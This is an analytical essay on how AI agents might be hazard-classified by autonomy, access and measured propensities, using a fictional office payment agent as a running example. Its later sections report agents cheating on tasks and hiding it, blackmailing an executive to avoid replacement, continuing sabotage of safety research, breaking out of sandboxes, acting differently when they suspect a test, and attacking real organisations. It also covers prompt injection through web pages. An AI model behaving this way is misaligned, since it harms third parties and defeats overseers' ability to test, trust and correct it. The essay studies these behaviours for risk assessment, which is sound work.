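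Another objection, from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that nobody can take precautions against harm they cannot foresee. Abungu points out that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and thinks the rule could encourage general caution, for example through more transparent designs.

The proposal is deliberately limited to physical and psychological injury. It excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help a supplier whose payment the office agent sent to the wrong account. *Position*, the paper by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues behind Interface's brief, has a wider scope. It uses an agent's autonomy, complexity and adaptability to identify categories of foreseeable harm in liability law more generally.

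### Autonomy without access

Anyone using these grades would first need to know which scale they came from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, distinguishes scales that grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role, in five levels from 1 to 5: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If a manager approves each payment, the office agent is at level 4 on this scale and level 3 on Mitchell's. If the manager starts approving every payment without reading it, the agent is arguably at level 5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale but still at level 3 on Mitchell's.

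A single agreed scale would remove that confusion, but autonomy would still be an unreliable guide to harm. An agent that works unsupervised all night on an isolated computer, analysing a copy of last year's ledger, is highly autonomous, but the worst it can do is write a bad report. The office agent asks before every payment, but a tired manager may approve 200 requests before lunch. With a limit of 500 euros per payment, the most it can send in a 200-payment month is 100,000 euros. With a limit of 50,000 euros, it is 10 million. The agent's grade on Feng and colleagues' scale is the same in both cases because the manager's role is the same.

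Interface partly answers this, because access to tools and the outside world is one of its three criteria. However, its levels work best when breadth, control and access rise together. The night-time analyst scores high on control and low on access, while a supervised agent with full access to the bank account scores low on control and high on access. Placing either at level 3 as a compromise would hide what a regulator most needs to know.

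Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from both the agent's capability and its environment. The night-time analyst is then not a counterexample, because they never meant an agent's level to describe its surroundings. This is a good defence of the scale, but it also means that autonomy alone cannot serve as a hazard class. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* accordingly uses their levels as one part of a wider risk score.

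Another approach is to include the consequences of an agent's actions in its level. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) allows a level 3 system to carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. A level 4 system may also carry out highly critical acts, within a bounded domain and subject to a rule on reversibility. Raising the office agent's payment limit could therefore raise its level. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as critical, and the answer depends on the organization, since a payment of 5,000 euros that a bank would barely notice could ruin a small charity.

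*Lost in Definition*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, recommends that defence agencies assess a system by its role in the organisation. They would record where it sits in the workflow, what it may start without approval and who is responsible when it acts. The paper gives the example of a planning assistant that people still nominally supervise. Once it is in use, staff officers debate their options less, and nobody is sure who is to blame for a flawed plan. Recording these details would reveal when a supervised agent has too much power, but each organisation that uses the agent would need a separate assessment.

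### Autonomy that changes during a task

An agent's independence can also change within minutes. Suppose the manager approves the first 40 invoices one by one, then types "just do the rest". The agent pays the other 160 without individual approval. It may also start other agents, which the manager has never seen, and hand some of the invoices to them.

Britain's law on cars handles a change of control through the formal demand and the transition period, so a court can work out who was responsible at the moment of a crash. Interface suggests that prompts and overrides could mark similar handover points for agents, but does not specify what those points should be. They are harder to define for an agent than for a car, where the law can refer to steering, accelerating and braking. Engin and Hand's approach would record the change as a movement in both authority and process autonomy. That record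 would be useful afterwards, but the 160 payments would probably have gone out before anyone looked at it.

A regulator could instead grade the agent by the most independent mode that its settings allow, much as the IAEA assumes that somebody will carry a radioactive source without its shielding. This approach is simple and cautious, but it would put most general-purpose agents in the top class, since most users can tell them to carry on without asking. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which could limit an agent's independence. The office agent's certificate might require approval for every payment above 500 euros. The payment service itself would have to refuse any larger payment that had not been approved, so that the limit still held when the manager typed "just do the rest".

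## Proposals to score access and permissions

A payment service that blocks large payments limits an office agent whether the agent asks before every step or works alone all night. Some researchers therefore classify a deployment, meaning a system together with its task, its workplace and everything it can access there. Under their proposals, the same agent could be in one class at a charity and another at a bank.

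### The Loss of Control Playbook

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, look for ways to keep people able to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Ideally, they would start from a system's capabilities and propensities, but they set these aside because researchers do not agree on which ones could lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities they consist of, or how much of each is too much.

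The International AI Safety Report mentions persuasion and hacking in connection with loss of control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists different capabilities. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at automating the work of an entry-level researcher, whereas one of Google DeepMind's depended on how much AI had already sped up AI development. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, but not towards a common scale. There was also no agreed way to count two capabilities that are each below a threshold but dangerous together.

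A company can decide where to use an agent and what to connect it to without settling any of this. Stix and colleagues propose that it examine three factors. The first is the *deployment context*, which covers both the task and the place where the system is used. In a high-stakes context, a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army works in a military environment, but they would call the context high-stakes only if the system had a task such as selecting targets.

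The company first decides whether the context is high-stakes. Either way, it then works out how a failure could spread through connected systems. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The second factor is *affordances*, such as the office agent's mailbox, ledger and payment service. The company asks whether the task needs each one. It then considers every action the affordance makes possible and what could go wrong, and blocks as many of those actions as it can.

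The company does this blocking through *permissions*, the third factor. It gives the agent only the permissions its task requires and weighs the benefit of any others against the loss of oversight. For instance, an agent permitted to run any code can do so without its user knowing. The company must also account for the possibility that a future system will persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more affordances or permissions.

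The company can realistically consider every action a payment service can take, because there are only a few. A web browser or a tool that runs code allows too many, but STPA's categories of unsafe actions would give the company a starting point.

These steps lead to a set of restrictions, with no overall score. The Playbook does contain a scale, but it measures outcomes. To build it, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They rated each scenario for *severity* (how many people it harms, and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to stop), using economic cost as a stand-in for both:

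rating = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The logarithm compresses the enormous range of costs, so each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. A cost of $550 trillion, the highest among the scenarios, gets 100. The scale has three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Rating | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below 62 (about $1.4 billion) | 0 |
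| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | From 62 up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | At or near 100 | 4 |

The $1.4 billion line is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national risks. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, the office agent's monthly maximum of 100,000 euros rates about 34, and the 10 million euros possible with the higher payment limit rates about 47. Both are deviations. So is a real case that Stix and colleagues cite, in which an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. The scale is too coarse for most decisions an ordinary firm has to make.

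It also has only one dimension in practice, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same rating on both. They think this is close enough for these 12 scenarios, and suggest further research on cases where the two differ. For example, a power cut might be very expensive but last only a day.

### Linking risks to controls

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a procedure that an organisation can repeat for each agent it uses. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework traces risks to three sources:

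- **Components:** the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- **Design:** how several agents fit together, what each may access, and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities:** the actions the system can carry out by itself with the tools it has, such as running code, editing files or making business transactions.

"Capability" in this sense depends on access. If the firm disconnects the payment service, the office agent loses the capability to make business transactions, even though its model has not changed.

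Khoo and colleagues prefer to list capabilities rather than tools because lists of tools go out of date quickly. Several search tools may do the same job, and one tool for managing software may let an agent both read code and change it. They also think people without technical training find it easier to discuss actions than tools.

For each source, the organisation asks how it could fail and what harm would follow. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. For example, an agent that can search the web may read a malicious page containing hidden instructions. The framework's controls for this risk are a filter that detects such attacks, a filter that cleans web text before the model reads it, and a structured search service used instead of copying whole pages. Some controls are compulsory, some can be adapted, and others are recommended only for high-risk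 systems.

The organisation then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and adds controls where both ratings reach thresholds it has chosen. Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary systems:

| | Research assistant | App builder |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that could apply | 38 | 48 |
| Threshold for impact | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold for likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

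The app builder has more risks partly because it can run code and change files and partly because its owner is more cautious, so the last row can't be used to compare the two systems. A risk rated 3 for both impact and likelihood would need controls at the second company but not at the first, even if both used the same agent. For this reason, the GHS forbids countries to change its limits. Khoo and colleagues wrote their framework for use inside an organisation, where setting its own threshold causes fewer problems.

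### Scoring the office agent with TrustX

Unlike the Singaporean framework with the same initials, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* assigns each agent a single tier. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions and averages the scores.

Suppose the office agent can at first only read the firm's mail and ledger and report to the manager. Later, the firm lets it pay known suppliers up to 500 euros at a time and record the payments. The model, its memory and the manager's supervision stay the same. These scores are one reasonable reading of the published rubric:

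| Dimension | Read-only | With payments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | It works by itself, but the manager can step in |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | Its decisions concern one task |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | A wrong match now leads to a wrong payment and a wrong record |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | It moves from reading to carrying out transactions |
| System reach | 2 | 3 | It now reaches an outside payment service |
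| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | Mistakes now affect the accounts department |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | It remembers things within a session |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | The firm can recover only some payments |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | The mail is confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | 2 | It combines mail with the ledger |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | Data now leaves by a second, controlled route |
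| **Total** | **17** | **24** | |
| **Average** | **17/12 = 1.42** | **24/12 = 2.00** | |

Tier 1 is for agents that score 1 on everything. An agent goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into Tier 3 if it scores 3 on anything or is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. The read-only agent is therefore in Tier 2 and the paying agent in Tier 3. The recommended controls rise from measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring to outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

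The average has no effect on either result. An agent with all 1s always averages 1, and no agent can average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on something. As published, the rules depend mostly on an agent's highest score. This is partly intentional, because the paper holds that no number of low scores should offset a high one. It acknowledges that critics may find this too restrictive, and gives the example of voice technology that Britain's health service adopted despite its high-risk features. It answers that spotting such features early helps developers add safeguards.

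A rule based on the highest score is very sensitive to individual judgements. If the firm's mail includes regulated personal data, data sensitivity rises to 3, which puts even the read-only agent in Tier 3. Giving it the power to spend money would then not change its tier. The rubric also doesn't score amounts of money. Raising the payment limit from 500 to 50,000 euros might increase the blast radius from 2 to 3, for a total of 25, but the agent would still be in Tier 3.

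The paper's own example shows how far assessors could differ. It gives a typical transaction agent a total score of 15, which puts the agent in Tier 2. It scores the agent's action authority as 1, although the rubric reserves 1 for agents that only read or advise and gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. A score of 3 would put the agent in Tier 3. It would alarm a chemical inspector if a test's designers and someone following their instructions reached different categories. The paper lists subjective scoring as a limitation. It also calls the result a static snapshot and recommends repeating the assessment after any significant change.

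### Updating the estimate as conditions change

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that keeps re-estimating an AI system's risk while people use it. They define risk as expected harm over a chosen period:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

R is the risk, ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it does, and p(ω) is its probability. Σ means multiplying harm by probability for each outcome and adding up the results.

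Suppose that in one month the office agent has a 95% chance of causing no loss, a 4% chance of making one wrong payment at the limit, and a 1% chance of being tricked into sending all 200 payments, each at the limit, to a criminal. With a limit of 500 euros, R = 0.04 × 500 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,020 euros. With a limit of 50,000 euros, R is 102,000 euros. R rises with the limit, while the agent's TrustX tier stays the same. The probabilities in this example are invented, and most of the work in calculating R is finding the real ones.

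Banerjee and Raju divide the risk approximately among the system's data (D), hardware (H) and model (M), and give each part a maximum, called a budget:

R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M

B = B_D + B_H + B_M

B is the total budget, and each part of R must stay within its own part of B. If the firm can tolerate an expected loss of 2,000 euros a month, only the agent with the lower payment limit fits the budget.

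The monitor cannot observe these risks directly, so it infers them from behaviour. It predicts what the system will do next, measures how surprising the actual result is, estimates which part is responsible, and may restrict that part. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers doctors' questions about combining medicines. It usually gives cautious answers, but this time it answers confidently, without a source, that no special monitoring is needed. The monitor had given such an answer a 4% chance, so the answer's surprise score is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, above the alarm threshold of 2.5.

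A surprising answer is not necessarily harmful, so the monitor also calculates the probability that each part's risk is elevated. For data, this probability is 0.977, far above the allowed 0.3. The monitor then switches off a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. This lowers the predicted probability for data to 0.02.

All the numbers in this example are made up, and Banerjee and Raju say they have not yet validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They prove that the monitor can keep risk within budget over a set period with high probability, but the proof assumes that the monitor's probability estimates are well calibrated and that effective interventions are available.

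The three-part split also has no separate term for permissions or human supervision, though Banerjee and Raju say such terms could be added. While running, the monitor tracks only what the system receives, what it does and the monitor's own past interventions. If the manager raised the payment limit to 50,000 euros and the agent went on paying the same small bills, the monitor would detect nothing unusual, even though the possible loss would be a hundred times larger.

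### Singapore's ten principles

Many organisations already recommend limiting what agents can reach. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include a companion report that collects such advice from governments, companies and researchers. It matches ten kinds of danger with ten principles, without scoring anything. For the office agent, the principles might mean:

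| Principle | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Allow payments only while the agent is paying bills |
| Traceable identity | Give the agent its own credentials, separate from the manager's |
| Auditability | Keep a record of every payment that the agent can't alter |
| Validated deployment | Test it on old invoices, then start with a small limit |
| Adversarial resilience | Send it fake invoices and hidden instructions |
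| Multi-agent stability | Test it together with the other agents it deals with |
| Runtime assurance | Use a separate program to check whether its behaviour has drifted |
| Interruptibility | Let the manager stop it by a route that it doesn't control |
| Legibility | Show why it matched each invoice to an order |
| Human oversight | Require approval for unusual, irreversible or high-stakes payments |

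Casper and Mindermann apply least privilege, an old rule in computer security, to the agent's current task. Permissions should change as the task changes, and any increase should need explicit authorization. Under this rule, the agent that was told to clear the mailbox could have sorted the job applications but would have needed further permission to send rejections.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it complicates classification. If an agent's permissions change several times a day, its class must either change with them or be based on the broadest permissions the agent could receive. Casper and Mindermann accept that approving a deployment once is not enough and call for reassessment while the agent operates.

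They would also have developers build in the checks, deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) set limits that suit the task, and cloud companies provide isolated places for agents to run. Isolation has to cover both files and network connections. They cite Anthropic's finding that a compromised agent can use whichever one is left open to get around the limits on the other.

Perplexity and Anthropic warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them, as the office manager did. Anthropic's data on real use are a little more encouraging. Experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agents more often, so at least some of these users are still watching.

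### Whether the scores predict harm

None of these works reports evidence that deployments with higher scores cause more harm. Stix and colleagues deliberately do not estimate how likely their scenarios are. Khoo and colleagues support each risk in their draft register with a real example or an academic study, which shows that such things can happen, but they leave testing the risks and controls to future work. The published TrustX and CENTRY scores are illustrations. Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory. They report growing agreement among governments and developers, but some of these groups draw on one another's work, and they could agree on a checklist without anyone having tested it.

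The chemical and radiation schemes have much stronger evidence behind them, because LD50s and D values are based on doses known to kill or injure. In a comparable test for agents, assessors would score several hundred deployments without knowing how they turned out, then compare the losses in each tier over the next year. Insurers might be well placed to run it. The test would be most informative about small, frequent losses and might provide little evidence about disasters, which are rare. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which minor incidents are warnings of something worse.

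Some limits don't need this kind of evidence. If the bank refuses any payment above 500 euros, no single payment can exceed that amount, whatever the agent attempts. An agent with no connection to the payment service cannot pay anyone through it. A firm can rely on such limits without believing that an agent scoring 24 is more dangerous than one scoring 17. But the limits work only if the agent can't get around them.

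### An agent that obtains more access

A class based on the access a system was given is unreliable if the system can obtain more. The office agent might warn the manager that bills will be late unless the limit goes up, or it might find a password in the mail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test also went beyond the access their developers intended.

Stix and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think future systems may persuade or pressure people into giving them more access, or get around the restrictions in unforeseeable ways. They also expect companies to loosen the restrictions voluntarily, because an agent with more access is more useful and competitors may already have one. They intend their three factors to reduce risk now and in the near future, alongside research on capabilities.

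For the longer term, they describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control, or could get the access by itself. Loss of control would then need only a trigger. This could be misalignment, where the system pursues goals people did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, which could still happen if researchers solved alignment. Their example of a malfunction involves a rare string of text, "SolidGoldMagikarp", that led early language models to give bizarre answers. When asked what the string referred to, one model explained the word "distribute".

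Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state would probably face loss of control eventually, but they do not estimate the yearly chance. If it were one in a million, the chance over a century would be only about one in 10,000. A model that misreads a strange word is also very different from one that escapes human control. Still, nobody can show that the chance is that small, and Stix and colleagues argue that every change to a system, its permissions or its surroundings means taking the risk again.

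They advise staying out of the vulnerable state for as long as possible, and relying on several layers of protection if that fails. These layers include tests before deployment, controls on what the system can affect, constant monitoring by people and AI, and emergency plans.

This reasonably answers the claim that the proposals neglect the system itself, but it brings back the problem they set aside. To know whether the office agent's limits will hold, the firm has to know whether the agent could break into the payment service or persuade the manager to lift the limits, and whether it would try.

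## Whether an agent's dangerous properties can be measured and stay fixed

Whether the office agent's limits will hold depends on its capability and its propensities. A regulator could base a hazard class on either one if three of the conditions that hold for chemicals also held for the agent: a standard test measures the property, the property changes only in known ways, and the agent does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

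### How closely toxicity tests agree

Toxicity tests are less repeatable than the GHS's precise category limits suggest. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated rat studies of up to 2,441 chemicals. Two studies of the same chemical put it in the same hazard category only about 60% of the time. The researchers found nothing in the chemicals themselves that explained the variation and concluded that it probably came from differences in the rats or the laboratories' procedures.

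One estimate of the margin of uncertainty on a single LD50 is ±0.24 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.7 either way. With that margin, a measured LD50 of 100 mg/kg corresponds to a range of about 58 to 174 mg/kg, all within Category 3, but a measured LD50 of 60 mg/kg corresponds to a range of about 35 to 104 mg/kg, so the chemical could belong in Category 2 or 3.

The lethal dose of a chemical can differ greatly between species. Killing half of a group of hamsters takes about a thousand times as much of the dioxin TCDD, per kilogram of body weight, as killing half of a group of guinea pigs.

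Tests for AI agents can therefore be fairly rough and still match the chemical standard. If two laboratories' results were usually within a factor of two of each other, and the laboratories sometimes put an agent one category too high or too low, they would be doing about as well as toxicologists.

### Tools, computing time and capability

A capability score describes a model under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the tested system, such as its exact version, from its "operational context". This context includes the system's tools, settings, and inference budget, which is how much computing it may use to produce its answers.

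Tools alone can make a large difference to what a model can do. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real software problems to fix. It solved 2.7% when it received a selection of files and had to answer at once, 11% when it could use an ordinary command line, and 18% when it had commands designed for language models. These percentages are out of date, since current models do far better on such problems, but the highest was almost seven times the lowest without any retraining.

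More computing time has a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A customer can get this improvement without technical skill by raising the budget.

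A rulebook could specify the tools and the budget for testing an agent, much as the GHS prescribes particular tests for physical hazards. The class would then be accurate for the agent as tested, but if a customer connected a better tool, the agent would become more capable and keep the same label. The GHS solves a similar problem with explosives by classifying them together with their packaging, but an agent's tools, unlike packaging, improve every few months.

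Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tried Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. METR still judged, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This may well be right, but it is an expert's overall judgement, and another expert could reasonably have reached a different one from the same results.

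Retraining also changes a model's capabilities, sometimes without a change of name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested about a month after the original launch. This version completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. This is the easiest kind of change to manage, because the developer knows when it has retrained a model. A class could apply to an exact version and lapse when the developer replaces that version.

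One version of a model can also be released under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everybody, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A class for the underlying model would give both products the same label and hide the difference that matters most to a customer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, because AISI ran the tests with the safeguards off.

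### Cheating as a measurable propensity

The best evidence that propensities are measurable comes from tests of cheating. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

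| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash both come from Google and faced the same scenarios, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two models must differ in some way that affects their behaviour. A regulator would therefore have to test each model separately, because the developer's identity is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

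The test can sort models into a few broad groups, as the GHS does with poisons, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. Faisal gives the uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A firm could avoid giving the first model that kind of work, but would have to watch the second all the time. (Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps.)

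Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If the office agent did something disastrous once in 10,000 payments, a test of this size would almost certainly miss it. A firm making 200 payments a month might not see it for four years, but across 1,000 such firms it would happen about 20 times a month.

A low cheating score does not guarantee other good behaviour. When Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A single propensity grade would have to combine results on cheating and prompt injection, and the right weights depend on the agent's work. An agent that reads mail from strangers needs resistance to prompt injection more than one that only sorts the firm's own files.

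Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers do not train models on them. As a result, another laboratory can't repeat the test exactly, whereas any competent laboratory can repeat an LD50 study. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

Other testers have trouble counting how often models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated detector may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, presents its own counts as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

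*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. This is much closer to a standard laboratory method, but the automatic count covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

### The same model in a different situation

Gray Swan holds the scenarios fixed and changes the model. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) also compares models, but it holds the model fixed and changes the scenario as well. The results of changing the scenario give much less support for rating each model with a single number.

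Its researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

When the researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the agent's goals and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. In another variation, they kept the pressure but told the agents not to do such things, which reduced blackmail but did not come close to ending it.

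For classification, the important result is that the blackmail rate rose from almost zero to 96% with no change to the model's weights. These rates do not predict how often an office agent would blackmail its manager, because the researchers deliberately left the agents few other options and put the compromising message in plain view. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use, and the models tested are now well out of date.

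The effect of a poison also varies with the test conditions. A small enough dose of cyanide kills no rats and a large enough dose kills them all, and the LD50 is the dose that kills half. But toxicologists vary only the dose, and everyone agrees on how to measure it. Results in the blackmail scenario vary with the threat to the agent, the agent's goals, its instructions and the contents of its mailbox. Nobody has a unit for any of these, so there is no obvious halfway point to use as a standard.

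AISI found a smaller effect of the same kind when it tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. It saw no sabotage when the models started from scratch. When it instead placed them partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A test that used only the first kind of start would have given all four models the same clean result. The second kind showed a difference between them, so some property of the models persists from run to run, but a tester has to know which situations will reveal it.

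### Evaluation awareness

Agents may also behave differently when they recognize that they are, or may be, under test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

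The higher rate is more than eight times the lower, but this does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour. A model that has already decided on blackmail might be more inclined to call the situation real. Asking the question may also have changed the behaviour, since even the higher rate is well below 96%.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much this could matter. Anthropic tested whether models would stay inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

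This appears to be a large improvement in a few months. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Estimates of how often Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being evaluated vary with the method. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version did so in 96% of runs in one test, though it did not necessarily believe it was being evaluated in all of those runs.

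Anthropic used a stricter measure in its audits, in which an AI judge searches evidence from inside the model for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

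A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose, as a worst case, that Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it recognised the test. All the bad runs would then come from the remaining scenarios, and the rate among those would be:

rate when unaware = 3.1% / (1 − share of scenarios with awareness)

| Share of scenarios with awareness | Worst-case rate when unaware |
|---|---|
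| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, so they are only illustrations here. At 43% awareness, most of the improvement over Mythos 5 would remain even in the worst case. Awareness would have to reach about 92% before it could account for the whole improvement, assuming Mythos 5's 39% was accurate. The improvement is therefore probably largely real, but nobody can say how much of it is real without knowing how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

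### When a suspected test makes behaviour worse

An incident with Mythos 5 makes it difficult to treat evaluation awareness as a simple bias and always assume that real behaviour is worse than the test suggests. During an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in 9 of 43 runs, with the safeguards that Anthropic normally applies to its public models turned off.

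AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Claude Opus 4 had behaved better when it believed the scenario was a test, but Mythos 5 behaved worse because it treated the test as an excuse.

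Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A model's answers about its situation are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. This seems right, since a model that misjudges whether a situation is real during a test could also do so when working in an office.

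Later models behaved better in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models are more aware of being tested. The newer models belong in a safer class if training made the difference, but their class should not change if awareness did.

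Developers can try to check whether a test looks like real work to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer used another AI model to count Beam's remarks about being tested, both in safety tests and in ordinary use. The two rates were about the same, except in jailbreak tests. This is reassuring, but the report notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic likewise acknowledges, among the limitations of its August risk report, that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

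### Where the difference from a toxicity test lies

Two LD50 studies of the same chemical can disagree more than two good tests of the same agent do. But the LD50 results differ because the rats and procedures vary, while the chemical stays the same. An agent's test results differ because the agent itself behaves differently depending on its tools, the story told in its emails and any signs that the story is invented.

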